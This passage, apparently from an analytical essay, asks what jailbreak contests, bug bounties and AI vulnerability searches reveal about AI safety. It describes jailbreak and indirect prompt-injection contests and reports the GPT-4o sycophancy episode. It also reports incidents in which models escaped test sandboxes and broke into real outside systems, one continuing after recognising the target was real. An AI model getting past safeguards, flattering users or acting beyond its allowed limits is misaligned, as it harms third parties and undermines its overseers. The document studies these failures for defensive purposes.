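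If AI searchers keep finding the same flaws, there may be few enough within their reach to find them all. Mozilla argues that there are, saying that "the defects are finite", that Mythos Preview can find every category of vulnerability that humans can, and that none of the bugs it found was beyond an elite human researcher. Attackers had an advantage because they could spend months looking for one flaw that defenders had missed. If a machine can find all such flaws with little effort, defenders can find them first.

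Mozilla knows its own code, and its argument is stronger for a browser that people designed to be understandable than for software in general. But its own experience gives reason to doubt it. Opus 4.6 scanned nearly 6,000 Firefox files and produced 112 reports, of which 22 were vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview then found 12 times as many vulnerabilities in the same browser within weeks. A larger search may explain some of the difference, but the first search clearly hadn't come close to finding them all.

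The Linux results are a similar reason for caution, since OpenAI's agents confirmed their 948 flaws there in November, months after Anthropic had started searching it. Eclypsium, a firmware security company, says Mythos Preview also missed at least one important flaw in the core of Linux. The best test of Mozilla's prediction would be to search an unchanged copy of a program with each new model. If the flaws are running out, each model should find fewer new ones than the last, even if it is better at finding them. Mozilla itself warns that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand, in which case bugs might multiply as fast as the tools improve.

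### What the quiet years were worth

The flaws found in 2026 show that the earlier record badly underestimated how many existed, though it was a better guide to how many attacks would occur. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 flaws that attackers exploited in 2025 before a fix was available, across all the software that Google's threat analysts track. The annual count had stayed between 60 and 100 for four years. Carlini and colleagues reported thousands of serious flaws after a few weeks of searching, mostly in open-source software. Attackers were evidently using a tiny fraction of the existing flaws, either because they couldn't find the rest or because they already had enough.

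Firefox was probably reasonably safe to use in 2025, given the attackers of that year, even though it still had more than a few serious flaws. It is easy to confuse being safe to use with having few flaws, because a record of few reported problems supports both conclusions as long as searchers' abilities stay the same. When Mythos Preview became available, Microsoft's engineers worried less about the flaws themselves, which had been there for years, than about the weeks they had left before attackers had similar tools.

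The audits and fuzzing of EDK II increased the number of attempts but did little to reduce *u* from the earlier worked example, the chance that nobody tries the right kind of input. Searching every file with a capable model should reduce *u* much more, so finding nothing in such a search is stronger evidence of safety than finding nothing through a bounty. But ten companies that use the same two or three models may still all miss the same flaw.

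## What happened when people were invited to break AI models?

The organisers of AI jailbreak contests know how many people tried to break a model and how many failed, numbers that the public record of jailbreaks almost never includes. In several cases, a second group also attacked the same system or a closely related one. The contests are therefore a good test of how strongly a lack of successful attacks indicates that a model is safe.

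### Two months without a universal jailbreak

Anthropic trains its safeguard classifiers on examples that an AI model writes from a list of rules that the company calls a constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first large test of a prototype, which guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

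About 800 people applied to take part through HackerOne. An AI model scored most of them for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic invited 405. About 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. They received ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to all ten. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give. Anthropic told participants how the system worked and which of their answers had passed, and allowed one retry for most of the test.

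Participants sent in 113 reports in two months, and none of them answered all ten questions. Anthropic's public announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), put the effort at more than 3,000 hours. The researchers' best estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% range of 3,242 to 7,417. They warn that this estimate may be too high because it relies partly on participants' self-reported hours.

The clean result applied only to universal jailbreaks. Nine reports got answers to more than six of the ten questions, and more than 30 got an answer to the easiest one. Under a stricter standard, which required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report got answers to more than five. Sharma and colleagues think many of the high-scoring answers passed the automatic grader without being much use to anyone. Still, the result depended on how a universal jailbreak was defined. *Constitutional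 Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Anthropic, describes a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on "a majority of target queries". Some of the nine might have qualified under that description.

One report at first seemed to show a way to get the model to answer everything. Anthropic found that a programming error had let through up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) after the classifier flagged an answer as harmful. It didn't count the report because it blamed the way it had set up the system, not the classifier, but a real attacker could still have used the error.

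The prototype also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which made it impractical to release. The test was good evidence that a very strict classifier could resist a couple of hundred capable people for two months, but much weaker evidence about any classifier that the public would tolerate.

### Five days, then four winners

Anthropic then reworked the classifiers to refuse far fewer harmless questions. From February 3 to 10, 2025, it let the public attack a demo with eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Participants spent about 3,700 hours in total on more than 300,000 chats.

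In Anthropic's jailbreak challenge, nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four entrants, including a team of two, did so on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged that the team had found a universal jailbreak and that another winner had found a borderline one. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, the other two used several separate jailbreaks.

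| | First test | Public demo |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active, by invitation | 339, open to anyone |
| Length | Two months | One week |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours | 3,700 hours |
| System | Strict prototype | Different version, focused on chemical weapons |
| Questions | Ten | Eight |
| Feedback | After each report, usually with one retry | Immediate, from an automatic grader |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
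| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, plus one borderline |

Two features made the demo easier to break than a live service. Participants learned immediately from the grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to make a chemical weapon would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In a live service, it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them and patched any weakness it found.

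With so many differences between the tests, we can't tell which one mattered most. But the results may not need much explaining. The first test was too small to rule out the success rate seen in the second. Applying the 3/*n* rule to people, 183 failures give an upper limit of about 1.6% on the chance that the next person from the same pool would succeed. In the demo, one entrant in 339 found a universal jailbreak, or 0.3%. If that had also been the true rate in the first test, all 183 people would still have failed about 58% of the time. (Anthropic's chart shows 339 people passing the first level, so the total apparently leaves out anyone who never got that far. If so, the true rate in the demo was lower still.)

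The demo also shows how much a result can depend on when the test stops. If Anthropic had planned the demo for five days, it would have reported a clean result. Littlewood and Strigini's formula would then have given a 71% (5/7) chance of two more clean days. That was too optimistic, because the participants had spent the five days working through the levels and learning from the grader. Anthropic had also waited until the third day to announce a prize of $10,000 for the first person to pass every level and $20,000 for the first to do it with a universal jailbreak.

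### Half a million attempts, then a new group

Anthropic kept paying outsiders to attack later versions. Cunningham and colleagues compared four of these versions by the number of serious jailbreaks found in each. A jailbreak was serious if it got answers to at least six of eight questions with half the detail an unguarded model would give. To count as universal in this comparison, it had to get answers to all eight.

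| Classifier system | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Attempts per serious jailbreak | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 4 |
| One check on both together | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 0 |
| Version for live use | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 0 |

The trend is encouraging, but the numbers are small. If the newest version were no better than the oldest, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The newest version's improvement over the two-stage version could easily be luck. The evidence is even weaker than this calculation implies, because one person's attempts aren't independent. Anthropic also changed the rewards and half of the questions before testing the last two versions.

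Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts on the two-stage version without finding a universal jailbreak. But according to a footnote in the paper, experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. In terms of the earlier worked example, *n* was high, but *u*, the chance that everyone in the bounty would miss the right kind of input, was evidently not small.

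Over an estimated 1,736 hours, the version for live use has had about a third as many attempts as the two-stage version. Its clean record in the bounty is therefore less impressive than the two-stage version's, and outside experts still broke that version.

### Contests on AI agents

AI agents create another risk, because an outsider may be able to hijack an agent working for somebody else. One method is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a large contest to attack agents from March 8 to April 6, 2025. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, sponsored it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others.

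*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition in which participants attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios. In one, they had to get a shopping agent to buy a gun for a user identified to it as 14. The organisers hid the models' names and introduced new scenarios every week. An automated judge ruled on each attempt, and participants could appeal to human experts. Prizes totalled $171,800.

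Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to break the models. They succeeded more than 62,000 times, or about once in 29 attempts, and broke every model repeatedly. Many of these successes may have exploited the same weaknesses, because some prizes rewarded the number of successes, which gave people a reason to reuse whatever worked. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports on later research also suggesting that a larger collection of attacks may be one attack repeated.

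Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, nearly five times the 5.7% rate for direct requests in the chat. An organiser who had tested only the chat would have underestimated how vulnerable the agents were.

OpenAI's o3 was added to the contest late, and the researchers warn that this may have inflated its failure rate. By then, participants had had weeks to develop attacks on the other models, and successful attacks often worked on more than one model. The researchers later tried 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. Most of the models broke the rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 tries. A newly released model may have no record of failures only because nobody has tried earlier attacks on it yet.

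Gray Swan has since made the contests a regular event. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists six rounds on indirect prompt injection between late 2025 and August 2026. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes one with 13 models. The organisers disguised the models' names and listed them in a different order for each participant, so the default choice, the model at the top, was effectively random. This makes comparisons between models fairer, because participants might otherwise concentrate on a model with a reputation for being easy to break.

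In October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform, the Arena, with a $300,000 challenge. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection paid for the prizes. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that in the first contest, in 2024, participants broke some open Chinese models within minutes, and clever participants could usually break even the best-defended models within about a day. Models have become substantially more robust since then.

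However, Fredrikson said that fewer people are now able and willing to attack the leading models, because setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill. The top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne with a knack for breaking models. About 15,000 people still belong to the Arena's online community, but Fredrikson said the number would be shrinking without a lot of work by the company. As with bug bounties, fewer successes in future contests could therefore mean that the models are better or that fewer people are trying to break them.

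### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK institute also employs experts to attack models, usually in partnership with the developers, and measures how long the experts take to find a universal jailbreak. The best-known result comes from *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk about the team's work. One model took about ten minutes to break, while another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. The team has broken every system it has tested.

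Both times were for requests about biological misuse, which some developers defend especially well. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) and the talk also give times for other comparisons:

| What the team compared | Quicker to break | Slower to break |
|---|---|---|
| Two recent models from different developers, biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| Two kinds of harmful request to the same model | 10 minutes (not biological) | 5 hours (biological) |
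| A downloadable model and a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

Asking how hard "AI models" are to break therefore makes little sense. A developer could truthfully advertise that its model took five hours to break on biology, even if the same model could be broken on other subjects in ten minutes. Davies attributed the improvement to companies' investment in safeguards, not to smarter models. In data from the Gray Swan contest, differences in the models' general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attack.

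The institute's results from 2026 mostly concern cyberattacks, so they don't continue the same series. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem stopped the institute from checking the final version. The security company Penligent, describing OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6, says the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. OpenAI blocked those attacks, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

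A few weeks after its release, GPT-5.6 did well in a different test. The research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. The two sets of results for GPT-5.6 are compatible because OpenAI had changed the safeguards in between and the testers used different methods. But the leaderboard alone doesn't show how often another team had succeeded in attacking GPT-5.6 shortly before.

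### What the prizes can buy

OpenAI offers bounties for jailbreaks that could help someone make a biological weapon. For ChatGPT agent and then for GPT-5, it invited experienced researchers to find one prompt that would get the model to answer ten questions, and offered $25,000 to the first who succeeded. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same sum for answers to only five questions, through one desktop application. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty a permanent private program and doubled the top reward to $50,000.

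A higher reward suggests that OpenAI wants more skilled people to search harder for jailbreaks, which would make a period without a successful jailbreak more informative, but the reward itself isn't evidence that the safeguards work. The terms of the GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 bounties were also narrow. They required a single prompt that works from a clean chat without triggering moderation, while a real attacker might be willing to use five separate jailbreaks and have a few accounts blocked.

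Schneier's complaint that contest prizes are too small to attract experts still partly holds. Anthropic paid about $20 per estimated hour of work in its first test and about $15 in the public demo, and most participants earned nothing. But it avoided two of the other faults Schneier found in cracking contests by describing the system's design to participants in the first test and estimating their hours in both.

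An expert who could expect to win OpenAI's $50,000 with seven hours of work would earn more than $7,000 an hour. At that rate, a long period without a winner would be quite strong evidence that the task had become much harder, if it were known that suitable experts had access and tried. A private program makes this easier for OpenAI to find out, but harder for everyone else.

### How far to trust time-to-break

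The rise from ten minutes to seven hours is evidence that some safeguards now take more work to defeat, though Davies called time-to-break "a pretty rough metric". The extra time matters because many people who would misuse a model for ten minutes' work won't do so for seven hours' work. Most of them also lack the experts' skill, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer. A long attack also gives the developer more opportunity to notice an account that keeps setting off its classifiers.

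The size of the increase is harder to interpret. The ten-minute attack used a weakness that was already public, so the ten minutes don't include the time someone else spent discovering it. The team had to invent the seven-hour attack. If that attack became public, the next person might break the second model in minutes too, although the model would not have changed.

The times reported by people who found jailbreaks can also make a system look easier to break than it is for most people. The person who found the one serious jailbreak in Anthropic's version for live use needed 30 hours, but all the participants together spent about 1,736 hours. The first figure is relevant to a developer worried about one talented attacker, while the total is more useful for estimating how often a crowd like this will succeed. An average over only the people who succeeded leaves out everyone who gave up, so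 it can stay the same while success becomes much rarer.

Who attacks a model may matter more than anything else. The UK team broke a well-defended model in about seven hours, while the public needed some 3,700 hours to produce one universal jailbreak in Anthropic's demo. If the two systems had been equally hard to break, an hour of the UK team's work would have achieved as much as about 500 hours of the public's. The systems and tests differed, so the true ratio could be far from 500, but it is probably large. An assessor who adds up hours without considering who worked them could be wrong by a similar factor.

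This is why a period without a successful attack is weak evidence about how the next group of attackers will do. Suppose a system withstands 3,000 hours of attack by hobbyists. The 3/*n* rule then gives an upper limit of one success per 1,000 hours for similar hobbyists using similar methods. If an expert achieves as much in one hour as these hobbyists do in 100, the same record is compatible with one success per ten hours of expert attack.

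## Which AI failures do people look for, and which does nobody seek?

In the contests, the organisers chose the targets, so participants tried to get weapons instructions or hijack agents to win prizes. Most people who attack AI models choose their own targets and look for failures that entertain them or get them something they want. A failure that does neither can go unreported for years, even while thousands of people attack the same model.

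### Star Trek and cash machines

Two of Anderson's examples show that the attention a system gets depends little on how much it matters. German students attacked Sky's encryption just to watch *Star Trek*, while few people examined the banks' security processors, which protected people's accounts. Secrecy was only part of the reason, since manuals for some of the processors were available online. Few people had reason to read them until the first published attacks showed that the processors were vulnerable.

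Anderson argues that the assurance we can have in a component depends on the scrutiny it actually gets rather than the scrutiny it could get in theory. He adds that volunteers generally want to fix only the failures that irritate them, and that security failures often happen in the "boring bits" of a product, such as the code that runs a card reader.

Many people have tried to get a chat model to explain how to make drugs, but far fewer would spend time checking whether it fills in customs forms correctly, because that is boring.

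### Why people attack language models

Much of what we know about these people's motives comes from interviews in the first weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023 for *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023). They started with those who were most active in online discussions of jailbreaks and asked each person to suggest others. The group included professors, software engineers, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

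Most participants attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one said. Some liked the attention, including one whose ChatGPT parody had reached about 100,000 people. Others did it for a living or hoped to. Many also worried about harm, and one wanted to stop people believing that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had powerful AI under control.

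These motives are quite different but lead to similar targets. Participants described games where the player had to get a model to give a methamphetamine recipe, suggest crimes or recommend cannibalism. These games usually involve overcoming a refusal, and anyone can tell from a single answer whether the player has won. The most common metaphor for the model was a fortress. Someone who enjoys getting past a model's defenses has no reason to study one that is slightly too agreeable with everyone.

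The jailbreaks that people share online have the same bias. Inie and colleagues describe a study in which Liu and colleagues sorted 78 prompts from jailbreakchat.com into ten patterns. The prompts consistently got around ChatGPT's restrictions in 40 scenarios. A collection like this is useful evidence about ways to get past a refusal, but it provides little evidence about failures in which the model never refuses.

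The interviews include a few failures that nobody was seeking. One participant was testing a model meant to act as a counsellor. When he described some ordinary personal problems, the model told him to kill himself. Inie and colleagues sorted the harms that participants mentioned by whether the user wanted the harmful output and by who would suffer. Bias, which two participants raised, was the only entry under harm to other people that the user did not intend. The researchers had not asked about harms directly, so participants mentioned only what came to mind, but that is probably also what people test when they choose their own targets.

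The study left out criminals because the researchers were interested in people who share their results openly and mean no harm. A fraudster who wants help with scam messages, or someone who wants pornography that a model refuses to write, has more in common with the *Star Trek* students. Such people may work very hard to get what they want, but they have no use for finding out that the same model gives slightly bad pension advice.

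Most participants spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack. That was often enough in early 2023, but the UK AI Security Institute's experts have since needed several hours to break some well-defended models. Few people will work that long just for fun, so what people find now depends more on which failures someone pays them to look for.

### What developers pay for

The largest rewards for jailbreaks, such as OpenAI's $50,000, are for those that get a model to help with biological weapons. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a forum post that compares three companies' schemes, puts Anthropic's top reward at $35,000. Both companies admit only researchers they have approved, under confidentiality agreements.

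Anthropic has narrowed the scope of its offers as the rewards have risen. According to the post, an offer of up to $15,000 in August 2024 covered cybersecurity as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An offer of up to $25,000 in May 2025 covered only those weapons, and the $35,000 reward is for answers to a set of biological questions. It is reasonable to concentrate effort on what might be the worst outcome, but doing so gives hunters less reason to look for other failures.

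The bounties that anyone can enter mostly exclude jailbreaks. OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems in March, which excludes jailbreaks and mainly covers cases in which an outsider hijacks an agent or an agent does something harmful. Anthropic excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) from its public security bounty, and gives an email address for reporting them. Google excludes jailbreaks and what it calls alignment issues, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, and asks people to report them through its products.

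Ordinary security flaws earn much larger rewards than safety flaws. OpenAI raised its top reward for security flaws from $20,000 to $100,000 in 2025 (ITPro, *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*). *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a further increase in November 2026. OpenAI's public safety bounty had a maximum reward of $7,500 when it opened, according to Quinn.

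| What the searcher finds | Who pays | Top reward |
|---|---|---|
| An exceptional security flaw | OpenAI | $172,000 with bonuses |
| A universal jailbreak for biological weapons | OpenAI | $50,000 |
| A universal jailbreak for biological weapons | Anthropic | $35,000 |
| An attack through a leading AI product that changes a victim's account or data | Google | $20,000 before bonuses |
| A way to hijack an agent, or a similar safety flaw | OpenAI | $7,500 |
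| A jailbreak that produces rude language | None of the three | – |
| Flattery, subtly wrong advice or a small bias | None has a standing offer | – |

The maximum rewards make safety work look more lucrative than it usually is. The forum post reports that OpenAI's public safety bounty had paid for only six findings, and that the average payout over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. Its author thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, but also suggests that few people may know about the bounty or that OpenAI may interpret its terms narrowly. Six awards aren't enough to tell which explanation is right without some idea of how many people were searching.

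Google argues, with some justification, that a bounty is the wrong format for problems with what a model says. Bounties work best when a company can reproduce a flaw, agree that it is a flaw and then repair it. If Google paid for every rude answer, handling the reports would take up most of its staff's time. OpenAI will consider paying for problems outside its list, but only if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A model's tendency to flatter users would probably not meet the second condition, because it has no obvious discrete fix.

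Some of the rules also exclude flaws that attackers could use. OpenAI pays for a way of hijacking other people's agents only if it works at least half the time. An attack that works one time in five doesn't qualify, although a criminal who tried it on 1,000 people's agents would hijack about 200 of them.

Bounty hunters told Akgul and colleagues that scope mattered most when they chose where to search. If so, a bounty's published terms roughly indicate where paid outsiders have looked. A long period without an award is some evidence about the flaws those terms cover, but almost none about other flaws.

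### Failures that attract no attackers

Most of the failures that people neglect are hard to recognise from one conversation, so a person who found one would have little to show others. These failures may still be common or serious.

Flattery is one failure that nobody looks for. Researchers call it sycophancy, and it includes agreeing with users who are wrong and encouraging their bad decisions. Users often like the answers, and any single answer may be defensible, since people sometimes deserve praise. The harm may appear only after weeks of conversations, when someone has become dependent on the model or has talked himself into leaving his job. An attacker who starts a new chat for each attempt would never see that harm.

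Slightly wrong advice poses a different problem because the people who ask for it usually can't check it. Suppose 2% of a model's answers about combining medicines contain an error that only a pharmacist would notice, and one in 500 of the people asking is a pharmacist. Only one answer in 25,000 would be both wrong and read by someone who could tell. A developer who relied on complaints would underestimate the error rate by a factor of at least 500. Testing by thousands of hobbyists with no medical training would not help, because they could get a wrong answer on their first try and not notice.

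Even an expert who reads every answer may miss a small bias. For example, a model that screens job applications might recommend 50% of the men and 47% of equally qualified women. No single recommendation would prove the bias. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, a tester would need about 4,350 applications from each sex. Sending the same applications twice with only the names changed would take fewer, but it would still be a research project. A rejected applicant sees only one decision, and an employer with 200 applicants would have almost no chance of noticing the difference.

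A new model can also do worse than the old one on some tasks in ways that are hard to notice, such as writing clumsier code in an unpopular programming language or missing more clauses when summarising contracts. The work still looks finished, and users rarely have a better version to compare it with. Those who are disappointed may blame their own instructions. To show the decline, someone would have to give both models the same tasks and mark the results, preferably without knowing which model produced which. People have less reason to run this kind of test because there is no refusal to get past and usually no prize.

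In the formula from the earlier worked example, *u* was the chance that no searcher tries the right kind of input. For these failures, *u* must also include the chance that people get the bad output and don't recognise it. If *u* is 95%, even unlimited attempts with no reported failure would only lower an assessor's estimate of the chance that the flaw exists from 50% to about 49%.

### The GPT-4o update

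In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that made it much more flattering. The updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, an automated system scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores combine several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it is safe. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new signal probably rewarded agreement. OpenAI initially assessed that the new signal and other changes had each looked beneficial alone,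 but together had weakened the main signal that limited flattery.

The update then passed OpenAI's tests. It generally did well on the standard sets of test questions. OpenAI also gave it to a small number of users and compared their reactions with other people's, and these users seemed to like it. Some expert testers who tried the model by hand said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for flattery.

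None of the tests a model had to pass before release measured flattery either, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. A few testers were uneasy about the update, but OpenAI chose to release it anyway, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

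The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. Users complained, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation, which reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In about three days, ordinary users had exposed a failure that OpenAI's tests had missed.

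Jailbreakers would probably not have done better. An attacker wants the model to go along with whatever he asks, so he would find a more agreeable model convenient and wouldn't see it as a failure. An ordinary request for personal advice was also much more likely to bring out the flattery than an attempt to get a drug recipe. For this failure, a typical jailbreak attempt probably had a search multiplier below 1, so the same number of ordinary conversations would have been better evidence.

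But ordinary use had already failed to reveal the flattery in OpenAI's small trial, where ordinary users' reactions counted in favour of the update. The company was measuring whether people liked the answers, and flattery tends to make people like them more. A larger trial with the same measure would only have made OpenAI more confident in the update.

After the full release, by contrast, huge numbers of people could compare their experiences in public, and all of them had used a less flattering version a few days earlier. I suspect the sudden change mattered most. If GPT-4o had become slightly more flattering with each of ten updates, users might never have complained, and the lack of complaints would have looked like evidence that nothing was wrong.

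OpenAI responded by adding tests for flattery to its release process and treating behaviour problems as possible reasons to block a launch. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and it admitted that its tests would not catch everything. OpenAI now looks for flattery, but it started only after a public embarrassment, just as researchers became interested in the banks' processors only after an attack was published.

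### Researchers and journalists

Some academics and journalists do look for these failures. Academics can publish a careful study of bias or bad medical advice, and journalists can get a good story from a model that harms its users. They are the main reason *u* is below 100% for many of the failures described above.

During the GPT-4o episode, for example, a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated going hungry. ChatGPT supplied them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. This was adversarial probing, since the user chose the input to test whether the model would fail. The test took only one conversation and revealed a danger that a weapons jailbreak would not have revealed.

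However, the press tends to cover a failure after people already know about it. Willison (2025) wrote on April 30 that several journalists had contacted him about covering the flattery, but by then OpenAI had withdrawn the update. A reporter who hears about a failure can often produce a striking example in an afternoon. Without that hint, the reporter would have to guess which of a model's many habits to investigate.

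Academic studies can look for harm before there is a scandal, but they are slow and expensive. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's user forum, links the episode to a randomised trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks, and those who used it more each day tended to report more loneliness and emotional dependence. The researchers did not control how much each person used it, so the trial could not show whether heavy use made people lonelier or lonely people used it more.

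The results came out in March 2025, a month before the flattering update. OpenAI therefore already had research on emotional reliance, but says it had not yet added this work to its pre-release tests.

The time and people required also limit how many such failures anyone can study. A test for slow harm may need a thousand volunteers and a month, while a jailbreaker needs an afternoon and a chat window. A month is a large part of the time before the next model is released, so an assessor relying on this research should ask whether anyone has repeated it on the current version. Nobody has done such a study for most combinations of model, language and task.

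## Which AI systems and situations can the public not test?

Nobody outside OpenAI could have tested the model behind what the company's chief executive called the most severe incident it had seen, because OpenAI never released that model. GPT-4o's flattery, by contrast, could have been studied by anyone with a ChatGPT account and enough time. But even when people can use a model, they may be unable to recreate the circumstances in which it fails, and some flaws could stay hidden no matter how many inputs they try.

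### Systems with no public attackers

Developers often use a new model internally long before they release it. They never release some models and may offer others only to selected partners. Companies and governments also put models into systems that outsiders never see, such as a tool that helps a tax office choose which returns to audit. Breaking into such a system to test it would probably be a crime, which deters people who would publish their findings more than it deters criminals. If no outsider has tried to attack a model, the lack of published failures is no evidence that it is safe.

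Serious failures happened inside AI companies in 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a July test of how well several models could hack. The models ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products, in an environment that should have had no internet connection. They got onto the internet, broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems, and then broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data. They were mostly looking for answers to the test. They obtained some private data from Hugging Face, but OpenAI says the events didn't affect its customers' data. An internal research model did most of this.

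OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to understand the problem, even though its staff had far more access than any outsider. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know about the message board. An alarm on July 19 led to a proper investigation, and the next day OpenAI connected the activity to an intrusion that Hugging Face had already made public.

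OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, a model broke into the real systems of an outside organisation. There were three such organisations, and the two that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

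| Model | Runs | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Recognised that the target was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Suspected it was on the real internet, then concluded it was in a simulation and carried on |
| Internal research model | 1 | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That view is reasonable for runs in which the model had good reason to believe what it had been told, but less reasonable for the four runs in which Opus 4.7 recognised a real company and kept going.

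Only one of the three models was an internal prototype that Anthropic did not plan to release. For the other two, outsiders lacked access only to the test setting, in which the model was instructed to break into something and ran without safeguard classifiers. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked this behaviour. Someone who attacked the public product and failed might therefore have correctly concluded that the product blocks such behaviour, but would have learned little about how the same model behaved in Anthropic's tests.

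The European Union could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over these break-ins as early as December 2026, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The published cases are a small part of the total. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported in September that the two companies and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents from internal tests and real use. Mills's unnamed sources said many had not become public and most were not known to have caused real-world harm. The count includes failed attempts to get around safeguards, and some of the tests were designed to provoke misbehaviour.

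Nobody outside the companies can turn that count into a rate without knowing how many runs the companies examined. Anthropic has published one rate, from an experiment in which Claude Opus 5.5 could complete its task only by getting out of its test environment. The model tried to get out in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, 500,000 such runs would produce 7,500 attempts. Tens of thousands of incidents could therefore reflect a fairly low rate, though a low rate is not very comforting if one incident can be as serious as the one in July.

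The most capable models may become even harder for the public to test. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who describe unreleased models at both companies as far more powerful than the public ones and very hard to control in internal tests. Staff are debating whether to stop releasing future frontier models and use them only internally. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Keeping them internal would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but public attacks would then reveal less and less about the most powerful systems in use.

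### Situations that outsiders cannot stage

Even if OpenAI had released its internal model, a hobbyist with a chat window would probably not have discovered the July failure, because it depended on a combination of circumstances that would have been hard to recreate.

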